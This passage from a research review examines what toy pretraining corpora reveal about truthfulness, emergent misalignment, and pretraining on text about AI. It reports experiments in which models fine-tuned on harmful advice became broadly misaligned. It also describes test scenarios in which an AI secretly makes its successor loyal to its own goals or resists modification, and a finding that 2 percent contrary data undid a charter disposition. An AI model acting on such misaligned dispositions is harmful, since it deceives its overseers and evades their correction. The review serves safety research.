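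Pretrained models do react to false context. When two false sentences preceded a statement, Llama 3 8B gave its correct ending a probability about 4.6 times lower than after two true ones. Shifting its activations in the direction that separates true from false statements tended to raise this probability again. Ravfogel and colleagues also examined saved copies of Pythia-6.9B from different stages of pretraining:

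| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Probe score for true or false context (0.5 is guessing) | Extra uncertainty after false context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 | 0.005 |
| 10,000 | 54.7% | 0.67 | 0.286 |
| 80,000 | 82.2% | 0.80 | 0.419 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.83 | 0.518 |

The two phases overlap here, though the effect of false context keeps growing after memorisation has slowed. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that the phases overlap because the model keeps encountering new facts. They found no evidence that normalisation produces the separation in this model. Results from the toy corpus thus predicted the larger model's behaviour, but probably not the mechanism behind it.

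### One correct solution and one wrong one

Krestnikov's corpora have no speaker or neighbouring statement as a cue to which answer is true. The main corpus has 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factorisation, equation solving and differentiation. Each appears once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version, the errors are random, so 2(*x* + 3) might become 2*x* + 5. In the other, they follow a consistent false rule. For example, subtracting one inside the brackets before multiplying always turns 2(*x* + 3) into 2*x* + 4.

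Krestnikov trained models of 3.5 to 86 million parameters from scratch and tested them on new problems. The original test compared the correct solution with one wrong solution and counted how often the model gave the correct one a higher probability:

| Parameters | Random errors | Consistent false rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 65.3% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 74.6% | 44.5% |
| 26 million | 81.1% | 45.8% |
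| 86 million | 85.2% | 51.0% |

The first version of the study explained this difference by compression. A model that predicts text well can also be used to compress it, and the rules of correct mathematics take less space to store than a long list of random errors, each of which has to be memorised separately. A consistent false rule is as compact as the true one, so on this account the model should be as likely to learn it. The results seemed to fit, but a flaw in the test could produce the same pattern in a model with no preference at all.

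### How copying frequencies wins every comparison

Suppose that a problem has four possible random errors, each equally likely. Half of the solutions to such problems in the corpus are correct, and the other half are divided among the four errors. A model that only reproduces these frequencies gives the following probabilities:

| Solution to 2(*x* + 3) | Probability | Result of comparison with the correct solution |
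|---|---|---|
| 2*x* + 6 (correct) | 50% | – |
| 2*x* + 5 | 12.5% | correct solution wins |
| 2*x* + 7 | 12.5% | correct solution wins |
| 2*x* + 8 | 12.5% | correct solution wins |
| 3*x* + 6 | 12.5% | correct solution wins |

In this example with random errors, the correct solution wins every comparison and the model scores 100 percent, even though it assigns the wrong solutions together the same probability as the correct one. With a consistent false rule, there is only one wrong solution, and its probability is also 50 percent, so the comparison is a tie. The chance baseline of the pairwise test is therefore 100 percent in this example and 50 percent for the consistent rule. A score of 85 percent against random errors is below that baseline, so it is not evidence of a preference for truth.

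The current version of the study replaces the pairwise score with a summed share. Because the generator is known, Krestnikov can list every wrong solution it could have produced for a problem and add up the probabilities the model gives them:

$$S = \frac{p(\text{correct})}{p(\text{correct}) + \sum_i p(\text{wrong}_i)}$$

In the example, this gives 0.5 / (0.5 + 4 × 0.125), or 50 percent. If correct and wrong solutions are equally frequent in the corpus, the chance baseline is 50 percent no matter how many forms the errors take.

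### What remains after the correction

Against random errors, the 86-million-parameter model had a summed share of 59.0 percent and a pairwise score, over four random seeds, of 87.4 percent. The model therefore still preferred correct solutions, but its summed share was 9 points above the baseline, while its pairwise score was about 37 points above. Against the consistent false rule, models showed no preference for the correct solution. On problems whose two solutions had the same length, the share was between 46.7 and 49.3 percent across model sizes. Matching the lengths matters because the false rule tends to give slightly shorter solutions, which probably accounts for some of the low pairwise scores of small models.

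Correct and wrong solutions are equally common, so an ideal predictor would stay at 50 percent. The model's 59 percent reflects a preference for answers that follow a rule, presumably because they are easier to learn. It is unclear whether a model with much more training would keep this preference or move back towards 50 percent.

For smaller models, the summed share gives no evidence of a preference. Subtracting the published gaps between the two measures from the pairwise scores gives shares of roughly 12, 22 and 36 percent for the three smaller sizes. These low shares do not show that the models preferred wrong solutions, because the measure is biased downwards for weak models. A model that cannot solve the problems spreads its probability over many similar strings, nearly all of them wrong. If a problem has one correct solution and eight wrong ones, and a model gives all nine the same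 probability, the share is one ninth, or about 11 percent.

Below 86 million parameters, the two kinds of training give different results only when the models write their own solutions. At 86 million, a model trained with random errors solved 70.4 percent of factorisation problems, compared with 38.3 percent for one trained with the consistent rule. These figures don't show whether the models favour true answers or just frequent ones, because a model that copies frequencies and writes its most likely solution would always be right after training with random errors, and right about half the time after training with the consistent rule.

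Krestnikov also increased the number of random errors. The pairwise score had fallen as errors became more common, which the first version described as a gradual loss of the correct signal. The summed share falls too, but its baseline falls faster:

| Wrong solutions per correct one | Chance baseline | Summed share at 86M | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 56.3% | +6.3 |
| 2 | 33.3% | 44.9% | +11.6 |
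| 4 | 20.0% | 36.1% | +16.1 |

The share for one wrong solution is lower than 59.0 percent because this test used a less strict selection of problems. When Krestnikov included only problems with solutions of equal length, the differences were 7.3, 7.6 and 11.4 points. The preference for the correct solution does not seem to weaken when random errors outnumber correct solutions four to one, although these figures come from only two seeds.

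### Several false rules, and a learnable choice between them

In the first version, some corpora had several false rules, and the generator picked one at random for each problem. The smallest model's pairwise score rose from 46.6 percent with one false rule to 77.6 percent with two and 88.3 percent with ten. Krestnikov took this as support for the compression account, because each rule is compact but a model would also have to memorise which rule applies to which problem.

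A model that only copied frequencies would show the same jump. With two false rules, each wrong solution has a probability of 25 percent and the correct one has 50, so the model would favor the correct one. The current version of the study uses these corpora as a negative control and no longer as evidence for compression. Further experiments on how compactly the errors can be described also serve as negative controls. The study also withdraws other claims that failed its own controls, and now claims a preference for correct answers only for the 86-million-parameter models, where it appears on two corpora.

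In a better test, something in the problem determines which false rule applies, so a model can learn the whole false system, including the choice of rule. On the compression account, correct solutions should then lose their advantage. Krestnikov reports that a learnable choice did shift the summed share, and extended this test to models of up to 3.08 billion parameters. But the compared corpora also differed in other ways, and a share fell below the chance baseline for unresolved reasons. Krestnikov therefore offers compression only as a possible interpretation of the shift. The models with more than a billion parameters also trained on less than half of their corpus, so their results do not show what happens after long training.

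### Wikipedia with the names changed

To test natural text, Krestnikov took 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs and trained models on equal numbers of original and altered ones. Random alteration replaced each name with another of the same type, so Paris might become Kumamoto in one paragraph and another place in the next. Consistent alteration always made the same replacement, such as Tokyo for Paris and Japan for France.

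At 86 million parameters, the pairwise score was 71.4 percent after random alteration and 45.9 percent after consistent alteration. These scores resemble the mathematical result and have the same flaw in a more extreme form. Random alteration can replace Paris with any of thousands of names, so each replacement is rare, and a model that copied frequencies would score close to 100 percent.

The summed share does not solve the problem here. On paragraphs with a single name and an average of 2,764 possible replacements, it was between 1.6 and 4.0 percent. Models trained only on unaltered Wikipedia, which should have scored close to 100 percent, scored between 1.7 and 5.6 percent. There are so many wrong names that their tiny probabilities add up to more than the probability of the right one. The Wikipedia experiment therefore gives no evidence of a preference for truth over random errors.

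The consistent alteration has only one wrong name for each right one, so its result is easier to interpret. Both names had the same length in only 25 test paragraphs. On these, models trained on unaltered text gave the correct version a share of about 70 percent, and those trained on the consistent mixture gave it 52.4 percent on average, which is close to the baseline.

### When the falsehood is consistent

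Ravfogel and colleagues used random false answers, but their derivation extends to consistent ones. Suppose the generator gives each subject a second, false attribute and uses it in every false sequence. A model that has memorised both attributes but ignores the first pair has a loss of *H*(ρ) on *y′*, and one that uses the first pair has a loss of zero. This benefit is the same as with random errors, so training should still teach the model to tell true sequences from false ones. After a false pair, a model trained on random errors becomes uncertain, but one trained on consistent errors should predict the false attribute as confidently as it predicts the true one after a true pair.

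In Joshi and colleagues' corpus, the speakers' false readings were as regular as the true ones. The model computed both answers and gave the one that matched the speaker. A probe that separates "true" from "false" in such a model distinguishes between two systems, and only the researcher's labels determine which one counts as true.

When no cue is available, a model favours the more frequent of two consistent systems. In another corpus with a consistent false rule, Krestnikov varied the share of correct solutions. The smallest model favoured the correct solution in 27.8 percent of comparisons when 40 percent of solutions were correct, and in 9.6 percent when 20 percent were. The pairwise test is sound here because each problem has a single wrong solution. Together, the three studies suggest that next-token training gives truth no advantage over an equally regular and equally common falsehood.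 Truth can have an advantage over random errors because it is regular, but the direct evidence for this is modest and comes from one study.

False systems on the web are rarely as self-contained as these rules, since they can conflict with other facts. Krestnikov imitated this by adding a check to each solution, such as substituting the answer back into the equation. The remainder is always zero for a correct solution but varies from problem to problem for a false one. The pairwise score rose to 70.9 percent in the smallest model and 60.5 percent in the largest. On problems without a check, the smallest model scored 43.3 percent, showing no preference for correct solutions. The varying remainders may therefore have made false solutions harder to predict without making the model any less likely to use the false rule. Krestnikov did not measure the summed share, which might have helped to settle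 this.

Large models provide a partial parallel. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) examined official texts published with an error and later corrected, so the same wrong wording could spread through many copies. When five models answered questions about 59 such corrections, 45 percent of their decisive answers followed the wrong version. When the four larger models were shown both passages without labels, they mostly chose by position, and picked the same version in both orders for only 44 of 236 pairs. When labels identified the original and the correction, they chose the corrected version at least 99 percent of the time.

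## Dispositions in fully specified worlds

A model that has learned two equally regular systems of answers can be disposed to give one kind rather than the other. Researchers can measure this disposition in a toy world where the generator's rules define two coherent responses to each prompt, the model can produce either one, and some part of the training data favours one of them.

Suppose each prompt is a list, the rules allow either the first or the last item as the answer, and a model gives the last item 95 percent of the time. If the model never learned to pick out first items, it lacks an ability, so its answers are not evidence of a preference. If it gives the last item only for lists it saw in training, it may have memorised those replies. Researchers can rule out memorisation by testing the model on new lists. They can rule out a missing ability by checking that the model gave first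 items earlier in training, or that it starts to do so after very little further training.

They also need to count the answers that fit neither rule. If *v*<sub>2</sub> is the share of new prompts that the model answers with the second response, the effect of some further training is

$$\Delta v_2 = v_2^{\text{after}} - v_2^{\text{before}}$$

A rise in *v*<sub>2</sub> is purely a change of disposition only if answers that fit neither rule stay rare. If they become common, training has also damaged the model's ability.

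### Steps, domains and tasks

Askin and colleagues used this measure to study emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of harmful answer, such as insecure code, also makes it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. They wanted to know whether the change spreads to questions on the same topic or to requests of the same kind. They built artificial worlds so they could control both the topic and the kind of request exactly.

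Each world has a pool of hidden steps, which stand for ideas. Every step has its own context-free grammar, which can spell it out in several ways, each two to five tokens long. A domain, the counterpart of a topic such as medicine, consists of 16 steps and a graph with the probabilities of moving from one step to another. The generator takes a random walk of three to six steps through the graph and spells out each step. A task, the counterpart of a request such as advice or a summary, consists of a rule for choosing a step from the walk as the answer. The prompt contains a label for the task, followed by the spelled-out walk. The answer spells the chosen step in a new way, so the model cannot copy tokens from the prompt.

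The first world has 48 steps, five domains and six tasks. The domains and tasks combine into 30 cells. Every task has two answer variants. In one task, for example, variant 1 is the last step of the walk and variant 2 is the first. Askin and colleagues call variant 1 aligned and variant 2 misaligned.

They pretrained a GPT-2-small model from scratch on about 246 million tokens from all 30 cells, with variant 1 in 40 percent of the examples and variant 2 in 60 percent. They then aligned the model by fine-tuning it on variant 1 in every cell, after which it gave variant 1 at least 88 percent of the time in each. Finally, they misaligned it by fine-tuning it on variant 2 in a single cell, with ten updates of 16 examples each. Because the model had trained on both variants in every cell during pretraining, these 160 examples only had to change which one it gave.

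### How far the change spreads

The table shows what happened when the single cell belonged to the task in the last row. Each range covers all five domains, and two of the tasks share a range:

| Task | Variant 1 | Variant 2 | Rise in variant 2 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First or last | last step | first step | 28 to 39 |
| Most or least frequent | most frequent step | least frequent step | 59 to 78 |
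| Second or penultimate | second and last steps | penultimate and first steps | 11 to 21 |
| Extremes or middle | first and last steps | middle step | 11 to 21 |
| Majority or minority | step that fills over half the walk | first other step | about 0 |
| Unique or repeated (trained) | first step that occurs once | first step that occurs again | 84 to 93 |

On the trained task, the model switched to variant 2 almost as completely in the other domains as in the training domain, even in one that shared practically no transitions with the training domain. The share of answers that fit neither variant stayed near zero. The change therefore depended much more on the task than on the domain.

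This result follows partly from the design of the world. All six rules depend on the position or frequency of steps, not on which steps they are, and the prompt labels the task but not the domain. A model that has learned "last step" as one rule for all domains will therefore change in all of them at once.

Askin and colleagues suggest that the change strongly affected two other tasks because these also select a step by position or count, but that cannot be the whole explanation. A walk never visits the same step twice in a row, so a step can fill more than half of it only if the walk has three or five steps and that step alternates with others. In all other walks, the majority task falls back on the last step for variant 1 and the first step for variant 2, as in the first-or-last task. Yet the majority task's answers hardly changed. In a second, larger world, the researchers trained variant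 2 directly on the first-or-last task, and the majority task still changed by at most about 5 points. The model may have learned the two tasks separately under their different labels, even though their answers are usually the same.

The second world also has tasks that depend on which steps appear. The generator divides its 64 steps into two sets, and the answer is the first step of the walk that belongs to one set or the other. This let Askin and colleagues vary the overlap between different tasks' sets, from complete down to 33 percent, independently of the similarity between domains. The change spread further when the tasks or the domains were more similar, but task similarity mattered more. The two similarity scales are not directly comparable, so the experiment does not show how much more.

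In the first world, the change also spread further across domains on tasks that the aligned model answered more accurately. A model may solve a well-learned task with the same computation in every domain, so that changing it in one domain changes it in all. The pattern is based on only six tasks, and it was weaker but still present after the researchers allowed for how strongly the training cell itself had changed.

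### Changing the pretraining mix

Since the model starts blank, Askin and colleagues could also test whether pretraining affects how far a later change spreads. In the second world, they pretrained four models with variant 2 in 32.5, 55, 77.5 or 100 percent of the examples. They aligned all four identically, then misaligned each with eight updates on a single cell, once with the easiest task (first or last) and once with the hardest, which asks for every step of the walk that belongs to one of two sets. They measured spread as the average rate of variant 2 in the other 95 cells.

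For the easiest task, this rate stayed between 15 and 18 percent whatever the mix. For the hardest task, it rose from about 7 percent with the lowest share of variant 2 to about 15 percent with the highest, or from 20 to 37 percent of the rate in the trained cell.

These are rates after misalignment, not increases, so they include any variant-2 answers that remained after the alignment stage. Those remaining answers probably do not explain the rise. If they had grown with the share of variant 2, they should also have raised the rates in the experiments on the easiest task, which started from the same four aligned models and measured nearly the same cells.

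The rise may not reflect disposition alone. Dividing one set of figures by the other implies that the trained cell itself reached only about 35 to 41 percent variant 2 on the hardest task. A model that had seen less variant 2 in pretraining also had less practice at a difficult rule, so some of the difference may reflect ability. The researchers trained one model for each mix and leave open whether the result holds for natural language.

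### The same grid in natural language

For comparison, Askin and colleagues built a grid of English prompts that crosses three domains (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarisation). Each of the 12 cells has 4,100 training prompts, and every prompt has a safe and a harmful response. In one harmful response, the assistant tells a user who feels well on an antidepressant that they can simply stop taking it. The researchers fine-tuned chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on one cell at a time. Another language model graded the answers, and an answer counted as misaligned only if it was both harmful and coherent.

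The main pattern was the same as in the toy worlds. Misalignment usually spread most to prompts with the same task, and changing the topic made less difference. Advice and tutoring affected each other strongly, perhaps because both let the model tell the user what to do. The training task also affected the overall rate of misalignment. Averaged over all 12 cells, Llama 3.1 8B gave misaligned answers 69.4 percent of the time after training on tutoring and 22.7 percent after training on summarisation.

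Real prompts, unlike the toy prompts, vary in how much room they leave for an answer that is both coherent and harmful. A question about a risky investment leaves plenty, whereas a request to summarise a mathematical passage leaves very little. Prompts that left more room tended to produce more misaligned answers. A low rate of misaligned answers on other prompts may therefore mean only that no coherent harmful answer was available, in which case the test did not measure a disposition.

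Other evidence suggests that the spread depends on similarity. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) compared the original model's activations on test prompts with its activations on the harmful training data. Prompts closer to the training data tended to get more harmful answers after fine-tuning. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset.

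### A preference without harm

In the toy worlds, as in Joshi and colleagues' corpus of truthful and untruthful speakers, one kind of answer is worse than the other only because the researchers label it so. The worlds therefore model how a preference spreads, but they don't capture what makes emergent misalignment surprising. Bad medical advice and praise for dictators have little in common except that both are bad.

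Askin and colleagues acknowledge that the worlds do not represent the meaning of harmful responses. They argue that the worlds isolate how a change in one cell affects the others and make it practical to vary pretraining, and are not supposed to replace experiments in natural language. As support, they report that the worlds and natural-language experiments show the same spread by task, and that in both, adding a single direction to the model's activations can produce the misaligned answers.

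This is a good defence of using the worlds to study where a preference spreads, but it does not show that preferences spread for the same reasons in chat models. In the toy world, a change can cross domains because the rule is identical in all of them. In a chat model, it might cross them because the model has learned from its training text that people who give reckless medical advice also tend to give reckless financial advice. Testing such a connection requires text with meaning.

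### Stories about AI in pretraining

Tice and colleagues tested whether text about AI can give an assistant good or bad dispositions. They pretrained four models of 6.9 billion parameters on web text, then gave them 50 billion tokens of midtraining, a late stage of pretraining with higher-quality text. For two of the models, about 1 percent of the text consisted of generated articles, stories and other documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

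The test consisted of 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI designs its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to its own. The generated documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions, while the other 1,503 had no matching documents. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action before post-training:

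| Pretraining text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text and documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text and documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The documents about aligned AI had a large effect, and those about misaligned AI had a small one. Only the large effect also appeared on questions without matching documents. Each question appeared with its options in both orders, so a model that chose only by position would score 50 percent. The scores of 45 and 51 percent are weak evidence of any disposition, because a model that often failed to understand the scenarios would score about the same. The score of 9 percent is much harder to explain that way.

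After identical post-training, and with a prompt that asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained with aligned documents chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary web text. The model trained with misaligned documents fell between the two. The timing of the aligned documents made little difference, with post-trained models scoring 13.2 percent when the documents appeared throughout training and 15.2 percent when they appeared only in the last 1 percent. Adding the aligned documents lowered the average score on seven tests of general ability by 2 to 4 points.

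### Writing a persona into the corpus

The documents in that experiment describe how other AI systems behave. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) instead added text in the voice the assistant should later have. They call this voice a persona, meaning the traits, values and style that stay the same across everything one speaker writes. They wrote a constitution, a list of values such as honesty and respect for people's choices. Following this constitution, a language model wrote first-person comments on about 10 percent of the pretraining documents. The comments averaged 53 tokens, and each followed a special assistant token.

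The researchers trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion. One version had the comments throughout pretraining and another only in midtraining. Both versions learned from exactly the same tokens, so the comparison isolates the effect of timing unusually well. All the models then went through the same fine-tuning on conversations written in the persona's voice.

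The main test of values used moral dilemmas in which an AI can take a risky action, such as deceiving people. Most of the original labels for risky actions were unreliable, so the researchers used only the 42.8 percent that passed an audit. At the larger scale, the model that had the comments from the start chose risky actions 19 points less often than the one that had them only in midtraining. At the smaller scale, the gap was about 4 points. On difficult questions about the constitution, the advantage of starting early grew from about 7 points at the smaller scale to about 14 at the larger. Two scales that differ in both model size and amount of text are too few to establish a trend, but an experiment at the smaller scale alone would have missed most of the effect.

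Early comments did not help with everything. Adding them in midtraining was enough to make the models more resistant to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. On dilemmas about whether an AI should resist modification by humans, the model with no comments behaved best.

Comments from the start of pretraining led to safer choices only if the later conversations matched the persona. The researchers call this persona binding, because fine-tuning has to connect the assistant with a voice the model already learned. In another test, they removed every conversation that cited a particular article of the constitution. The model still cited that article 21 percent as often as it did after training on all the conversations, whereas a model without comments in pretraining never cited it. Something therefore carried over from pretraining, although citing an article is not the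 same as acting on it.

The two studies found different effects of timing. Late documents worked almost as well as early ones for Tice and colleagues, but late comments barely affected choices in moral dilemmas for Minder and colleagues. This may be because the documents about aligned AI covered situations like those in many of the test questions, while the comments did not target the dilemmas. Late additions may teach behaviour in familiar situations without changing values more broadly. The texts also differed in voice, and in a smaller experiment by Minder and colleagues, third-person comments did little to improve performance on the constitution questions.

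### How durable the dispositions are

Further training on unrelated material does not necessarily undo these dispositions. Tice and colleagues trained their finished models on another 728 million tokens of Python code and multiple-choice questions, and the rates of misaligned choices barely changed. Minder and colleagues continued training on 60,000 examples from chemistry education. All their models did worse on values, but those trained with comments from the start still did better than the others. Resistance to jailbreaks fell sharply in every model, but mixing in a small amount of the earlier safety data restored it.

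Training that contradicts a disposition is much more damaging. When Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their models on bad medical, financial or sports advice, all of them became broadly misaligned, including the one pretrained on documents about aligned AI.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, measured how little contradictory data it takes. They invented a world called Dispatch, in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. The AI's motive can be either to follow a charter or to choose the cheapest crew. The charter chooses among qualified crews by fixed priorities, the first of which is to pick the crew with the fewest voyages that year. Each motive leads to a definite answer, and a program can set the prices so that the two answers agree or conflict. Dispatch has the exact rules of a toy world, but the models had already learned English from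 ordinary pretraining.

Baines and colleagues trained the largest model, GLM-4.5-Air (about 110 billion parameters), on 190 million tokens of documents about AIs that follow the charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. When the motives later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. After the researchers replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 percent, with ones that favoured the cheapest crew, it followed the charter only 13 percent of the time.

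The 164 examples can have this much effect because they are the only ones that a model following the charter gets wrong, so all the pressure to change comes from them. The other 8,028 fit both motives equally well and so provide no evidence about which to follow. Askin and colleagues needed about 164 examples too to misalign their toy model, and in both cases the model could already give either answer. The reverse experiment had a smaller effect, perhaps because comparing prices is simpler than applying the charter. A model trained on documents about profit chose the cheapest crew 92 percent of the time before training on 164 examples that favoured the charter, and 46 percent of the time afterwards.

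The models that had stopped following the charter still explained and endorsed it in conversation about as often as those that followed it, so asking a model about its values is a poor test of its disposition.

Describing a rule was also a weak substitute for giving examples of its application. Baines and colleagues left two of the charter's seven clauses out of the fine-tuning examples. GLM-4.5-Air followed these clauses 53 percent of the time if it had read the charter documents and 19 percent if it had not. The benefit shrank when the documents described the two clauses without giving examples of an AI applying them. The documents' effect also depended on the type of post-training. In a model from the Gemma 4 family, they raised the rate of charter choices by 34 points after ordinary fine-tuning. After reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, the increase was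 only 8 points when the model answered without reasoning first. Most of these experiments used a single random seed.

*How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published by OpenAI in March 2026, raised similar doubts about the documents from Tice and colleagues. Researchers trained a model about the size of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, on 340 million tokens of these documents. One version was trained on documents about aligned AI, another on documents about misaligned AI, and a third on neither. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train all three to reason, without any safety training.

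On the original two-choice questions, the models ranked as expected, but the differences were smaller than in the original study. In ordinary conversations, the version trained on documents about aligned AI and the one trained on documents about misaligned AI behaved about equally well, and no worse than the version trained on neither. On tasks where the model acted as an agent, the three versions' averages did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents may have made alignment more prominent to the model, regardless of how the AIs in them behaved. The experiment added the documents only after ordinary pretraining, so it does not test Minder and colleagues' claim about starting early.

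### Which claims a toy world could test

Many of these claims are about timing and quantity, and a toy world could test them without any text about AI. Researchers could place the same variant-1 examples at the beginning or the end of pretraining, then measure how many variant-2 examples it takes to reverse the preference. They could also train models of different sizes to see whether the advantage of an early start grows steadily with size.

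The Dispatch result would also be easy to reproduce. The generator could choose walks on which two rules select the same step, add a small share on which they differ, and vary that share from zero upwards. If a toy model also switched at around 2 percent, this would suggest that the fragility comes from the ambiguous examples rather than from anything specific to large models or charters. Persona binding has a simple counterpart in which one speaker token marks variant-1 answers during pretraining, and fine-tuning then uses either the same token or a new one.

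A toy world cannot show whether training on text about AI changes how a model behaves as an AI. For that, the model has to recognise that a story about a machine is relevant to its own role, and connect different kinds of misconduct, such as lying to a supervisor and seizing resources. No rule in the toy worlds links these. OpenAI has suggested that stories of misconduct might improve behaviour, but that would take even more understanding, since the model would have to recognise the conduct as wrong.

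Toy corpora could still test the part of the claim that a description alone can create a disposition. A generator could include statements that a certain speaker always answers with the first step, but no answers by that speaker. Researchers would then prompt the model with the speaker's token and see which step it gives. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' tagged definitions affected answers even in a small model trained from scratch, which suggests that this might work.

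## How far toy corpora resemble web-scale pretraining

Toy experiments show directly only how models trained on toy corpora behave. Anyone who applies the results to models pretrained on web text relies on three premises:

- The mechanism that produces the effect in the toy model also operates in the web-trained model.
- Nothing that the toy corpus leaves out changes what this mechanism does.
- The effect keeps its direction as models and datasets grow. If the conclusion includes a number, the size of the effect has to carry over too.

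Results from a toy corpus can carry over to web-scale pretraining only in part. How a model ties facts to names seems to matter in ordinary pretrained models, as it did in bioS. But rewording adds only a few points in pretrained models, possibly because the web text that bioS leaves out already provides some of the same benefit.

Several researchers have repeated toy experiments on natural text and found effects in the same direction. At equal general loss, masking removed more biology knowledge from models trained on Wikipedia than filtering did. Misalignment spread mainly by task in English prompts, and models showed little preference for true names over consistently false ones in Wikipedia paragraphs. These results are encouraging, but the researchers built each natural dataset to resemble the toy corpus, so it lacked much of what distinguishes web text from toy data.

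### What toy corpora leave out

| Property | Typical toy corpus | Web-scale pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Duplication | The generator sets the number of copies and wordings | Unknown numbers of copies and near-copies |
| Frequency of facts | Often equal for all facts | A few facts are very common and most are rare |
| Links between facts | Attributes are mostly independent | Facts imply and explain one another |
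| Conflicting sources | None, or a planned share | An unknown share, often with no sign of which source is right |
| Tokens per parameter | Anything from less than one to many thousands | Tens of thousands for some small models |
| Competition for capacity | Little, unless researchers add other text | Each fact competes with all other patterns in the text |
| Text written by another model | All of it or none | An unknown share |

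Researchers can add most of these properties to a toy corpus one at a time. Adding uneven frequencies has changed results, and so has adding web text.

*Rethinking Pre-Pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which up to four passes over the same natural text were almost as useful as new text, but gains diminished rapidly after that. Toy experiments with hundreds of passes are far outside this range. On the web, some passages appear once, while others, such as software licences, appear in huge numbers of copies.

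Links between facts are harder to imitate. BioS has only one such link, between a person's employer and the city where they work. In web text, a person's employer is also correlated with their languages, colleagues and qualifications, so a model can infer facts it has never read. Such links may explain why OLMo 2's recall of known facts partly recovered when Palit and colleagues trained it on facts about invented people, but not when they trained it on facts about real products.

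The number of training tokens per parameter also varies widely. Lu and Zhang used between 0.7 and 5.1 when they trained models on biographies alone. A common rule for compute-efficient training is about 20 tokens per parameter, but developers of small models go far beyond it. According to *It's All Training*, Qwen3-0.6B trained on about 36 trillion tokens, or about 60,000 per parameter. Researchers can study such heavy training with little compute in toy experiments, as Marek and colleagues did with 6-million-parameter models.

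Text written by another model can affect training even when its content stays much the same. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) fine-tuned the pretrained model Qwen3.5-4B on two versions of the same answers, one with reasoning rewritten by GPT-4.1 and the other with reasoning rewritten by Qwen3.5-4B itself. The GPT-4.1 version instilled the intended trait more strongly, but it also lowered the model's score more on GPQA, a test of advanced science questions. A model trained from scratch has no earlier way of reasoning to lose, so training one on a toy corpus of generated stories could not reveal this harm.

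### The same biographies alone and in web text

The closest match between a toy corpus and a natural one comes from Lu and Zhang's study of 4-bit training. They divided invented people into nine equal groups and generated 1 biography for each person in the first group, 2 in the second, 4 in the third, and so on up to 256. Each biography had six sentences in random order, each in one of five wordings. They tested recall by giving the model a training sentence cut off just before the fact and checking its most likely next token, which measures storage rather than extraction.

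They used the same transformer layers in both settings, but other things differed:

| | Biographies alone | Biographies in web text |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 28.7 million | 42.5 million |
| Vocabulary | whole words | about 16,000 word pieces |
| Training steps | about 2,000 | about 30,500 |
| Training tokens | about 65 million | 1 billion |
| Tokens from biographies | about 65 million | 72 million |
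| Tokens per parameter | about 2.3 | about 24 |
| Facts with the widest gap between 4-bit and 16-bit recall | seen 2 to 4 times | seen 32 times |
| Extra exposures needed with 4-bit training | 1.32 times as many | 1.52 times as many |

Models trained only on biographies, in ordinary 16-bit precision, recalled about half of the facts they had seen one to eight times. In the web mixture, models rarely learned facts seen eight times or fewer, and recall rose from 20 to 80 percent between about 10 and 100 exposures.

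A delay in learning lowers recall most where the recall curve is steepest, so the location of the widest gap between 4-bit and 16-bit recall gives a rough idea of how far the curve moved. At the end of training, the gap was widest at two to four exposures for biographies alone and at 32 exposures in the mixture. A fact therefore needed roughly ten times as many exposures when the model also trained on web text.

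Most of this difference disappears if we measure the density of exposures instead of their number. Two to four exposures in 65 million tokens work out to one every 16 to 33 million tokens, and 32 exposures in a billion tokens work out to one every 31 million. This fits the evidence that a fact's share of the training data can matter more than its number of exposures. However, the groups are coarse, so the close match may be partly luck. It is also unclear why density would matter, since web text could compete for the model's capacity or the model could forget more between widely spaced exposures.

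The relative penalty for 4-bit training carried over better than the recall curve. It rose from 1.32 to 1.52, but part of the increase came from the test, since a 4-bit model also makes rounding errors when it answers. The figures were 1.26 and 1.30 when all the models answered in 16-bit arithmetic, and 1.25 and 1.22 when Lu and Zhang compared models at equal validation loss instead of after equal training.

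Someone who had studied only the toy corpus would therefore have predicted the relative difference fairly well, but misjudged the number of exposures a fact needs by a factor of about ten. Comparisons between two models trained on the same corpus may generally be safer to carry over than absolute numbers, because much of what the toy corpus leaves out affects both models alike. But this is a single case, with models of under 100 million parameters.

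The evidence for a shared mechanism is weaker. Lu and Zhang suspected that rounding to 4 bits adds noise to the gradients, which slows the learning of rare facts. When they rounded only the calculations that produce gradients, the model needed 1.13 times as many exposures. When they instead added random noise of matching size and pattern to 16-bit training, it needed 1.11 times as many. Noise is enough to cause a delay, but they tested this only in models trained purely on biographies. The similar delay in web text could have a different cause.

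They tested one remedy in both settings, an adaptation of NVIDIA's published 4-bit training recipe. On a logarithmic scale, it removed 42 percent of the extra exposures with biographies alone and an estimated 12 percent in the mixture. The mixture estimate is based on only three runs, and the true effect could be anything from a substantial benefit to a substantial harm. A remedy that works in the toy corpus may therefore work less well in web text, but there is too little data to tell.

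### Invented text in natural corpora

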